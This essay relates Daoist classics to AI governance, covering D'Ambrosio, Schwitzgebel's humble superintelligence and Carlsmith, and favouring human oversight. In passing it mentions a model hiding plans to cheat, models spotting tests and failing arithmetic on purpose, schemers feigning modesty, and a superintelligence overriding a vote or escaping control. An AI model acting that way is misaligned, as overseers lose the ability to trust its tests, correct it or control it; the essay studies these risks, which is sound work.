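In January 2025 the Italian publisher Tlon released *Hypnocracy* under the name of Jianwei Xun, an invented Chinese philosopher. The book argues that power now works by multiplying stories until nobody can hold on to a fixed point. Andrea Colamedici, the head of Tlon, had led a group that produced it with AI to demonstrate what it described. It became a bestseller, and journalists wanted to interview Xun.

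Capra connects Daoism with the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger thought that modern technology makes everything appear as stock to be used, so that a river looks like a power supply and a forest like timber. He called this *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing". His alternative was *Gelassenheit*, or "releasement", in which people let things be and stop seeing them only as means, but can keep their machines. Capra finds the same position in the story of the gardener. In Capra's reading, the problem is narrow purpose, and people can use technology critically without rejecting it.

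He illustrates narrow purpose with another story from chapter 20 of the *Zhuangzi*. Zhuangzi takes aim at a magpie that is about to seize a mantis, which is about to seize a cicada. Each hunter is so intent on its target that it forgets its own safety, and the park keeper catches Zhuangzi. Companies racing one another to build a more powerful AI could learn from the story.

Heidegger had read the Daoists, so his agreement with them is not independent confirmation. *Technology and the Way* (Nelson, 2014) describes how he knew the selection from the *Zhuangzi* that the philosopher Martin Buber published in German in 1910, and how he was still discussing its stories decades later. Buber took a similar view, saying in a 1928 lecture that Europeans could not return to a time before industrialization but could learn from *wuwei* to moderate their hunger for power.

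*Hypnocracy* warned against machine-made persuasion while being an example of it. Capra thinks revealing this redeemed the book, since it made readers think harder about manipulation. That benefit depended on disclosure, and an AI manipulating people for its own ends would have no reason to disclose what it was doing. Capra also finds hope in the history of art, because photography freed painters from having to produce likenesses, and writers may likewise find new things to do. But people who had lost control of their whole society would have no such alternative.

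### The promise of control

*A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises* (D'Ambrosio, 2025) is about what people hope to get from AI. D'Ambrosio, an American philosopher who works in Shanghai, thinks AI attracts people because it promises knowledge, prediction and control.

Most AI, as he describes it, finds correlations in records of what people have done and uses them to reach a target. When Netflix recommends the film *Emma*, it predicts that a viewer will click on the film if it appears on her screen, not that she would have looked for it herself. Showing her the film therefore helps make the prediction true. The same happens, with worse results, when a program sends police to districts where they have found crime before. They look harder there, find more, and add to the data behind the next prediction, so the program's forecasts can all come true and still give a false picture of where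 crime happens.

D'Ambrosio uses three chapters of the *Laozi* to challenge this promise. According to chapter 2, once everybody knows the good as good, "there is already not good". Any fixed standard marks whatever falls outside it as worthless. The sage therefore practises *wuwei*, which D'Ambrosio translates as "not acting-for". The sage still acts, but not for a goal set beforehand, and circumstances largely determine what he does. This translation makes the contrast with AI clearer, because developers train most systems to raise a score, which is a goal set beforehand.

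In chapter 18 of the Daodejing, people start to talk about humaneness and duty only after they have abandoned the great Dao. Filial piety appears when families quarrel, and loyal ministers appear when the state is in confusion. D'Ambrosio reads these virtues as symptoms of decline. He also sees them as an attempt to make people predictable, and quotes a Confucian claim that respectful sons and brothers rarely cause disorder. He says Daoists think people are too varied for this to work. Codes of AI ethics could also be seen as symptoms of a problem, since harmless tools don't need them, but they may help to fix the problem too.

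According to Chapter 57, which is about government, the more prohibitions there are, the poorer the people become, and the more laws there are, the more thieves. Sharp instruments bring confusion, and clever techniques make strange things happen. The sage says, "I do not act-for, and the people self-transform". D'Ambrosio acknowledges the objection that these are predictions too, and that the chapter openly explains how to win control of the world. He answers that the predictions are loose and paradoxical, and that people can predict and control a little if they don't aim for much precision.

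That answer works only if the *Laozi*'s advice to hold back is sincere. D'Ambrosio acknowledges in a note that the book can also be read as strategy for rulers, as it was in the *Han Feizi*, a classic of authoritarian statecraft. He treats that reading as outside the scope of his article, but it matters because if restraint is a technique for getting one's way, then *wuwei* is a subtle kind of control rather than an alternative to it.

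### "AI itself is an ethic"

D'Ambrosio's boldest claim, made about efforts to make AI ethical, is that "AI itself is an ethic". An ethical theory determines in advance what counts. A strict follower of Kant, for example, knows before hearing about a case that consequences don't matter. D'Ambrosio argues that AI also determines in advance what counts, whatever values its developers choose, because it has to turn every value into mathematics.

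D'Ambrosio gives the example of the economist Joshua Gans, who paid his daughter a sweet each time she helped her little brother use the toilet. She soon worked out that she could earn more sweets by making him drink more water. One suggested fix was to fine her in equal measure for such tricks. D'Ambrosio objects that both the payment and the fine treat being a sister as an optimization problem, and that the girl had learned to treat it the same way.

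The example shows convincingly that a score can displace what it was supposed to measure, but not that every mathematical system must represent the world mechanically. A digital recording of a cello suite consists entirely of numbers, yet people hear it as music. D'Ambrosio writes that AI leaves little if any room for ambiguity. This is a fair description of a program that gives a defendant a risk score from 1 to 10, but much less so of a language model that can explain three ways of reading a poem. What developers reward is a bigger problem than the system's use of calculation.

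He also considers a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to avoid fixed goals. The machine's only aim would be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from people's behaviour. D'Ambrosio objects that some preferences are bad, such as a wish to hurt somebody, and that people's preferences conflict. His Netflix example also suggests that a machine that influences behaviour while learning from it could make people want whatever is easiest to supply.

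His own suggestion is that the machine should *remain* uncertain, and not merely begin that way. He offers this as a more humble attitude, but there is also a practical argument for it. Suppose a household robot is wondering whether to throw out a box of old letters. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner would be glad of the space, which is worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that she would be heartbroken, which is worth minus 20. Here are its options:

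- If it acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- If it asks first, she will refuse in the bad case and lose nothing, so the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

If the robot is 99% sure that she wants the space, acting is worth 9.7 points and asking is worth 9.9. If asking wastes even half a point's worth of her time, the robot will stop asking. A machine has a reason to consult people and accept a refusal while it is uncertain, but it loses that reason once it becomes confident, even if it is wrong. D'Ambrosio's suggestion is therefore sound engineering, at least for a machine whose goal is to please its owner. A machine without that goal would throw out the letters whenever they were in its way.

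D'Ambrosio uses the *Laozi* and the *Zhuangzi* only as a prompt for reflection. He writes that the two books "have absolutely nothing to say about AI", and that a scholar who is sure how Laozi or Zhuangzi would settle a modern question has misunderstood them. This is more honest than most appeals to the classics, and it means that his evidence has to come from elsewhere. Nearly all of it comes from sociologists and computer scientists, so his warnings about biased predictions would hold without the *Laozi*. He takes from Daoism the habit of asking an earlier question. For instance, before people try to make a sentencing program fair, they might ask why they want judges to use one.

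### Two ways to distrust control

If people can't control much, they might cautiously conclude that they should not build anything that would be disastrous if they couldn't control it. The opposite, permissive conclusion is that they should stop trying to control the AI they have already built, because interference makes things worse.

Chapter 57 of the Daodejing has lines that support both cautious and permissive readings. A cautious reader can cite the lines on sharp instruments and clever techniques, along with the unused tools of chapter 80. A permissive reader can cite the lines on prohibitions and laws, and on people who transform themselves once the ruler leaves them alone. The OpenAI model that learned to hide its plans to cheat also supports the permissive reading, since it looks like a case of more laws making better thieves.

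The permissive reading, however, has to put AI in the place of the people. In chapter 57, the ruler holds back for the people's sake, and they become prosperous and honest by themselves. It is doubtful that an AI has a nature of its own that would unfold this way if its makers stood aside. In the chapter's terms, it belongs more naturally with the sharp instruments. Standing aside would not necessarily reduce the amount of control in the world either. A king who gives his powers to a meddling minister does not make his subjects any freer, and a superintelligence could meddle in far more detail than any minister, so people would be left alone only if it chose to hold back.

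The cautious reading has its own problem, because enforcing a decision not to build takes laws and inspectors, which chapter 57 also condemns. A few strict rules for the handful of companies that can train the most powerful models would conflict with the chapter less than thousands of rules for everybody who uses them, but they would still be prohibitions.

D'Ambrosio's advice is cautious. He thinks there would be less bias and unfairness if people adopted AI more slowly and thought harder about what it does and where they don't want it. He doesn't recommend giving up oversight of a powerful system, but he doesn't say how to keep it either, because his subject is people's attitude to AI. He writes that changing that attitude may not solve many serious problems but "could dissolve quite a few". A change in attitude would not solve the problem of an AI that was already escaping control.

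### A release decision

Suppose a company has trained a model that can work for days without supervision. Testers have found nothing seriously wrong with it, but they suspect it can distinguish tests from real use. The managers must decide whether to release it.

| Decision | Cautious reading | Permissive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Release it now? | Wait, or start with a few users, because the tests may predict little | Release it, because delay is one more attempt to control events |
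| Limits after release | Few but firm, and the company keeps the power to withdraw the model | As few as possible, and fewer as time goes on |
| If it misbehaves | Stop it and find the cause | Avoid penalties and let people and the model adapt |
| The next, stronger model | Don't train it until people understand this one | Train it and see what it becomes |

Distrust of prediction applies to safety tests as much as to film recommendations. It favours waiting, because passing a test is weak evidence of safety if the model may detect that it is being tested. But the cautious managers are already late, because on their reading they should have considered this before training began. Their second-best course, based on Chapter 80, is to keep the model without using it, if they can guard it.

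D'Ambrosio retells a story from the first chapter of the *Zhuangzi* about a family of silk bleachers who had a balm that prevented chapped hands. A stranger bought the recipe for what seemed to them a fortune, gave the balm to an army, won a battle and was rewarded with an estate. D'Ambrosio takes the story to show that the use of a thing depends on who is looking at it. This gives the managers a reason not to publish the model for anyone to download, because they can't foresee what a stranger will do with it and could never take it back.

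The permissive column makes sense in some cases. A company that tries to dictate the tone of every answer will probably annoy its users and make the model worse, and mistakes about tone are easy to correct. The danger comes from mistakes that nobody can correct. Mistaken caution delays a useful product by some months, which could matter a great deal to someone who needs a medicine it would have helped find. But if the permissive managers are wrong about a sufficiently powerful model, they may not get to make another decision.

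Delaying a model's release also achieves little if a rival releases a similar one the following week. Managers who hold back only their own model are in the gardener's position, and they need rules that bind their rivals as well.

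## A superintelligence that behaves like a Daoist sage

Most of the advice on restraint in the *Laozi* is for the powerful, so it would apply to AI if AI became the stronger party. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks engineers might be able to build a superintelligence disposed to hold back.

### A humble superintelligence

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would almost certainly destroy humanity. Schwitzgebel agrees that the chance of extinction is significant but is less sure that it would happen. He suggests that a superintelligence might be humanity's worthy descendant, preserving much of what is worth preserving, or that people might design it to be humble, cautious and multilateral. Most of the essay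 is about the second possibility.

A humble mind, in his sense, can disagree with someone and still see a significant chance that the other person is right. He compares it to a professor who could easily out-argue an undergraduate about Kant but accepts that the student may have understood a passage better. A superintelligence could stay humble by imagining another superintelligence that holds the opposite view.

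A cautious AI takes a small step, waits to see how others react, and often refrains from doing what it thinks best because that would be disruptive. Schwitzgebel defends this caution by arguing that if everyone ought to bring about whatever outcome they judge best, everyone becomes a "decider for the world". Even if 99% of people think a plan is a mistake, one dissenter may be able to carry it out alone.

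Suppose 100 AIs each consider a drastic plan, such as cooling the climate, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly judging it to be a good idea. If any of them may act alone, the chance that the plan goes ahead is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If ten have to agree, the chance is less than one in ten million. But these figures hold only if the AIs make their mistakes independently, and a hundred copies of one model would probably all make the same mistake.

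A multilateral AI seeks the support of others before it acts, including people and AIs "designed along different lines", which would help with the problem of copies. It presents both sides of an argument and doesn't manipulate anyone into agreeing. Schwitzgebel adds that two superintelligences may be unable to predict each other, because doing so might require running through all of the other's reasoning. This gives even a selfish AI a reason to be cautious with other AIs, though less so with people, who would be much easier to predict.

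Schwitzgebel offers two precedents for this attitude. One is Edmund Burke's argument against the French Revolution that nobody can foresee the consequences of sudden change. The other is Daoism, which Schwitzgebel takes to value the patterns of the world, including life and death, for their own sake. A Daoist superintelligence might see people "much as a nature lover views wild animals". It would neither exploit them nor manage them for their own good, and would let nature take its "sometimes painful course".

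He had set out the ethics behind this picture in *Harmonizing with the Dao* (2025). In this view, there is no single good to maximize, and a person's usual role is to support good things already happening, as a musician adds harmony to someone else's melody.

Schwitzgebel claims less than his title might suggest. He presents the Daoist superintelligence only as something that "one might imagine". He thinks engineers could "probably" design a superintelligence to be humble, but he doesn't explain how, and the aim is only to reduce the risk of extinction. Yi Zeng and his colleagues once predicted that a superintelligence would develop empathy by itself, but Schwitzgebel doesn't predict the same of humility.

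Schwitzgebel also has doubts about the Daoist version. A reader named Jared Harris commented that it was potentially unstable, since it might slide into preserving people's natural beauty against their wishes or manipulating them invisibly. Schwitzgebel replied that he was inclined to agree. Harris preferred the humility of the professor, who listens to the student and tries to see what is right in the objection. The nature lover in the Daoist picture doesn't consult the deer in this way.

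### The ruler nobody notices

The *Laozi*'s chapters on ruling are a good test of the idea of a Daoist superintelligence. Chapter 17 ranks four kinds of ruler. People barely know that the best one exists. They love and praise the next, fear the third and despise the last.

The wording of the first rank is uncertain. According to Chen's *The Annotated Critical Laozi* (2020), several later editions have "not" where the older ones have "below", so that the people do *not* know the ruler exists. James Legge's translation, *Tao Te Ching*, follows the later wording. Chen finds "not" more profound but keeps "below" because the Guodian bamboo slips support it.

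The one-character difference would matter a great deal if the ruler were an AI. However well an AI runs the water supply and the courts, people can question what it is doing and object only if they know it is in charge. If they don't know, they would also be wrong to say "We did it of ourselves", which is what worried Harris about this chapter.

Chen describes an attractive ideal in which the government is only an instrument in the people's service and never forces its authority on them, and the ruler is sincere. The chapter itself warns that people will not trust a ruler who lacks credibility. An AI could show its sincerity by keeping a public record of everything it did, and it would remain unobtrusive because most people would never read the record.

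Some readers think the *Laozi* goes further and recommends no government at all. Stamatov argues against this in *The Laozi and Anarchism* but accepts that the text allows both readings. On the anarchist reading, a Daoist superintelligence would refuse to rule, even lightly.

### The great state and the seabird

Chapter 61, on relations between states, advises a great state to lie low, like the lower reaches of a river, where all the streams meet. A great state wins over a small one by putting itself below it, and a small state wins a great one's acceptance the same way. Both get what they want, but the chapter ends by saying that the great one should stay low. Chen concludes that peace depends on the attitude of the great states, because aggression comes from their restlessness and greed.

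This chapter comes closer than any other chapter on rule to what people would want from a superintelligence. It puts the main burden on the stronger party and gives the weaker one something to gain. But the verb for what the great state does to the small one usually means "take". Chen reads it as "gather", so that the great state encloses and nourishes the small one. On either reading, humility is a way for the great state to bring the small one under its influence, and Chen himself says it earns the small state's "trust and submission".

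A small state in ancient China could also turn to another great state for protection, which gave each great state a practical reason to behave well. People would have a similar advantage only if there were several superintelligences that didn't cooperate against humans. Even in China the advantage didn't last, as the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BCE without putting itself below them.

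In chapter 18 of the *Zhuangzi*, a seabird lands outside the capital of Lu, and the local marquis is delighted and means well. In Legge's translation, quoted in *The Hermeneutics of Contentious Imagery* (Searle, 2019), he brings the bird to the ancestral temple, has solemn music played for it, and kills an ox, a sheep and a pig for its dinner. The bird looks at everything with dim eyes, eats and drinks nothing, and dies within three days. The marquis had fed it as he would have fed himself. According to the story, such a bird should be left to roost in the forest, float on the rivers and eat small fish.

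Confucius tells the story because he is worried about his disciple Yan Hui, who is about to lecture another ruler on ancient sages. The story applies just as well to a superintelligence that wants to be kind. If the machine valued order and safety, it might give people a perfectly safe life that made them miserable. Schwitzgebel makes a similar criticism of the Golden Rule when he asks what treat you would want if you were a prize-winning show poodle. There may be no fact about what "you" would want in that position.

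The story is a good argument against clumsy kindness, but the bird has no say in how it is treated. A host who knew more about seabirds would have let it go, and the bird would have been just as dependent on his judgement. Unlike the bird, people can tell the host what they want, but the story would support human control of AI only if the host also had to do as they asked.

### Straw dogs

Chapter 5 of the *Laozi* is much harder to use as reassurance, since in it the sage treats the people as straw dogs, just as heaven and earth treat all things. It describes heaven, earth and the sage as not *ren*, the Confucian word for humane or benevolent. D. C. Lau translated "not *ren*" as "ruthless". Legge remarked in a note, reproduced on Sacred Texts, that the straw dog illustration "does not seem a happy one".

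Most Chinese commentators have understood the chapter more gently. Chen takes it to mean that heaven and earth have no favourites and let things develop by themselves. He quotes Wing-tsit Chan, who called the translation "unkind" a gross misunderstanding. Su Zhe, a Song dynasty writer, explained that people dress up a straw dog for the sacrifice and tread on it afterwards because each is appropriate at the time, not because they love or hate it.

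Searle supports Su Zhe's reading with chapter 14 of the *Zhuangzi*, which also mentions straw dogs. Legge had referred his readers to that passage but quoted only the part in which passers-by trample the dogs. In the rest of it, a man who picks up a used straw dog and sleeps beside it will have nightmares. The man stands for Confucius, who clings to outdated ceremonies. The passage is therefore about knowing when to discard something, and it attributes no feelings to the dogs. Elsewhere Zhuangzi describes an ox that is led to sacrifice and wishes it were a calf again. Searle points out that Zhuangzi clearly pities the ox and could have written about the straw dogs in the same way if he had wanted readers to pity them.

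This clears the sage of cruelty, but living under him still isn't safe. People who worry about an indifferent superintelligence fear that it will use or discard them when doing so suits the moment, which is how Su Zhe describes the treatment of the straw dogs. The commentator Wang Bi's reading is no more comforting. He took the phrase to mean "grass and dogs" and observed that cattle eat grass and men eat dogs, although heaven and earth produced neither for that purpose.

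*Those Who Act Ruin It* (2024), a book on Daoist ethics, gives the most hopeful interpretation. It argues that nature has no moral order but that the sage still cares for everything impartially, like a mother or like rain that nourishes all living things. It connects chapter 5 of the *Daodejing* with chapter 7, where the sage puts himself last. On this reading, a Daoist superintelligence would care for everything without favorites.

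Even then, it matters whom the AI is impartial between. In chapter 5, heaven and earth are impartial between all things, while the sage is impartial between people. A good judge favours no citizen over another, but an AI that was impartial between a child and the bacteria infecting her would be dangerous. Engineers building a Daoist sage would have to give it the sage's impartiality rather than heaven's, although the chapter presents the sage as imitating heaven.

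### Keeping the people simple

Chapter 65 of the *Tao Te Ching* says that the ancients who practised the Dao well didn't use it to enlighten the people but, in Legge's translation, to make them "simple and ignorant." It says that the people are hard to govern because they know too much, and that a ruler who governs by cleverness is a curse to his state.

Chen rejects the idea that this is a policy of keeping people stupid. He takes *yu*, which can mean "foolish", to mean honest and unsophisticated here, and the "knowledge" that makes people hard to govern to mean cunning. He points out that the speaker in chapter 20 says he has the heart of a fool himself. The ruler has to become simple first, because scheming rulers produce scheming subjects.

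According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the line may be a deliberate paradox, meant to shock readers out of their respect for conventional learning. Or it may be meant literally, since advising a ruler to keep his people ignorant so that he could control them better was "not exactly extraordinary".

Chen's reading gives a superintelligence one good rule, not to get its way by tricks. It couldn't become simple in any other sense, because a machine that understands people better than they understand themselves can't unlearn that knowledge at will. A ruler who leads his people back to simplicity is also still deciding what their minds should be like. People need specialists who understand a powerful AI to check what it is doing, and an AI that discouraged such expertise, even gently, would weaken the check on itself. Schwitzgebel's multilateral AI would instead give people the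 arguments on both sides.

### A hundred road deaths a year

An invented example shows how much these passages differ in practice. In a large city, 100 people a year die on the roads. A superintelligence that already runs the city's self-driving cars forecasts that the number would fall to 5 if people stopped driving. Each year of delay would therefore mean 95 more deaths, or about eight a month.

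| Passage | What the system would do | Who decides about driving | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Laozi* 17 | Make its cars so cheap and convenient that people give up driving and think it was their own idea | The system | Falls gradually towards 5 |
| *Laozi* 61 | Offer to take over and accept a refusal | The city | 5 or 100 |
| The seabird | Learn what driving means to people before changing anything | The system, with better information | Depends on what it learns |
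| *Laozi* 5, read as letting things be | Leave the roads alone | The system, by declining to act | 100 |
| *Laozi* 5, read as impartial care | Protect everyone equally by ending human driving | The system | 5 |
| *Laozi* 65, read as keeping people ignorant | Keep the forecast secret | The system | Whatever suits its plan |
| *Laozi* 65, read as honest simplicity | Publish the forecast and use no tricks to win consent | The city, if the system accepts its answer | 5 or 100 |

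Chapter 5 of the *Laozi* alone supports both doing nothing and ending human driving, so an engineer can't decide between them by telling the system to follow the text. Schwitzgebel's nature lover would presumably not intervene, since on that view road deaths are part of nature's sometimes painful course. Few parents whose daughter had been killed by a lorry would admire this restraint once they learned that the system could have prevented her death.

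Schwitzgebel might not accept that outcome either. In another post from 2025, *Diversity, Disability, Death, and the Dao*, he says Zhuangzi welcomes death "at the right time and in the right way". In *Harmonizing with the Dao*, he counts cutting a valuable pattern short as disharmony, and dying in a car crash at twenty seems a clear case. But driving is a human pattern too, and some people love it or earn their living by it. He says there needn't be a formula for such conflicts, and concedes that Daoism's tendency not to urge effective social action is arguably a weakness.

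His cautious AI would begin with a trial. Suppose it ended human driving for a year in one district, where 10 of the 100 deaths occur. On average, the trial would save 9.5 lives, but switching the whole city at once would save another 85.5 elsewhere.

That is a large loss, but the forecast might leave out rare disasters. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a fault makes every car in the city crash at the same time and kills 10,000 people. That adds an average of 100 deaths a year, which is more than the 95 lives saved. A trial in one district probably wouldn't reveal the fault, since 99 trials out of 100 would end without such an accident. Caution is still worthwhile here, mainly because it limits the damage from mistakes, in this case to a tenth of the cars.

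Under the best policy in the table, which combines chapter 61 with Chen's reading of chapter 65, the system says what it knows, makes an offer and lets the city choose. Doctors treat patients in much the same way, and the reasons for doing so are clear without the *Laozi*. In this example, however, the city decides only because the system allows it to. If the system changed its mind after a vote it thought foolish, the voters would have no way to enforce their decision.

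### Do they bow back?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, considers how people should approach a mind that may be stronger than they are. In the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he argues for gentleness and describes the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*. In the film, Craig Foster, a burnt-out film-maker, dives into the same South African kelp forest every day and meets an octopus. One day she reaches out and touches his hand, and later she rides on it. She lives for only about a year, and Foster watches her die.

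Carlsmith wishes that people approached AI with more of this care and curiosity. Calling an AI a "tool" or "competitor" leaves out the possibility that it is a fellow creature, which he thinks some AIs may be. But he notes that Foster had little to fear from an octopus. If a superintelligence existed, people would be in the octopus's position. They would depend on the superintelligence's gentleness, and their own would do little to protect them.

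His other example is Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. Treadwell loved the bears and refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site said Treadwell seemed to think that he and the bears would bond as "children of the universe". Carlsmith has some sympathy for that idea and might bow to aliens or AIs because they share the same world, but he asks whether they bow back.

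Chapter 61 advises the great state to bow first, but this doesn't show that it will. Evidence would also be harder to get from an AI than from a bear. Werner Herzog, who made a film about Treadwell, saw only a half-bored interest in food in the bears' faces. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to understand people extremely well, and thinks they could be funny and gracious, with "pitch-perfect table manners". Developers train them to seem human, and they may have reasons of their own to seem more attached to people than they are. A modest tone would be poor evidence that an AI was a sage, because a schemer would use the same tone.

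Carlsmith thinks people can care about AIs and still protect themselves from them. Knowing that an enemy soldier has a family and fears of his own is no reason to surrender to him, and Treadwell could have loved the bears just as much from behind an electric fence. For AI, this suggests treating a system decently while keeping the means to restrain it, at least as long as people are strong enough to do so.

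### From a norm to a trained disposition

The main objection to a Daoist superintelligence is that the *Laozi* and the *Zhuangzi* describe how a wise ruler behaves but offer no way to make a stronger agent wise. A minister who recited chapter 61 of the *Laozi* to a king couldn't make him follow it.

The *Laozi* tries to persuade rulers by appealing to their self-interest. Chapter 64 says that those who act fail and those who grasp things lose them, and chapter 66 says that the people will gladly support a ruler who puts himself below them. These appeals had some force because a king needed his people to grow his food and fight his wars, and they could rebel or move to another state if he treated them badly enough. The same appeals would fail with a superintelligence that needed nobody.

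Engineers can reasonably reply that they are in a better position than the king's minister. As Carlsmith says of the comparison with aliens, "we get to build the aliens in question". Nobody could train the king of Qin from birth, but developers can choose what an AI learns and which behaviour they reward. A norm might therefore be very useful as a training target, even if pleading with a finished superintelligence to follow it would be useless.

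Developers can already do this with Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. A model critiques its own answers against a list of written principles, revises the answers, and is then trained on the revisions. A developer could add a principle based on chapter 61, such as "When you are the stronger party, make an offer and accept a refusal." Given the city's traffic problem, the model might first draft a plan to ban driving, identify the conflict with the principle, and replace the plan with a proposal for the voters.

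In a later essay, Carlsmith explains why developers can't avoid choosing some values for AI. He discusses C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, which warns that a generation able to determine the values of all later ones would become their tyrant. Lewis calls the source of true values the "Tao", but he means a moral law common to all cultures, not the Dao of the *Laozi*. Lewis contrasts old birds that teach young birds to fly with a poultry-keeper who shapes birds for purposes they know nothing about. Carlsmith takes the worry seriously, but replies that AI has no natural default that developers could leave alone, and that on Yudkowsky's view the easiest defaults would kill everyone. Since developers have to choose some values, a disposition to restraint would at least make an AI less likely to control people's values in the way Lewis feared.

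For this reply to succeed, developers would have to show several things that neither Schwitzgebel nor the classics establish.

"Behave like a Daoist sage" is too imprecise a norm for a superintelligence, since it could produce a system that secretly steers a city or one that watches people die. To rule out such systems, the developers would have to write most of the rule themselves, specifying that the AI tells people what it is doing, counts their deaths as a serious loss, and accepts their decisions.

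They would also need evidence that the model has the disposition and isn't just imitating it. Good behaviour in tests would not be enough, because a model can fake its results, as some did when they failed arithmetic on purpose. It would help if researchers could read the model's motives from its network, and if its restraint held up when they gave it convincing opportunities to seize power. But they most need to know how it would behave if it had real supremacy over humanity, and they can't safely test that.

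The restraint must then last while the superintelligence goes on learning and perhaps designs its own successor. That successor might not share the restraint, just as a king who follows chapter 17 can have a son who doesn't. An AI that was humble about all its views might also doubt the value of humility, and conclude that it should let its successor be bolder.

Finally, one restrained superintelligence would not protect people from another that lacked restraint. If a rival company built an aggressive system, a nature lover might let it compete with humans, as it would let wolves hunt elk. A multilateral AI might still be asking for everyone's approval when the rival acted. The *Laozi* permits a reluctant war of defence, so a Daoist sage could fight, but developers would have to make it strong enough to win and be sure it would stand down afterwards.
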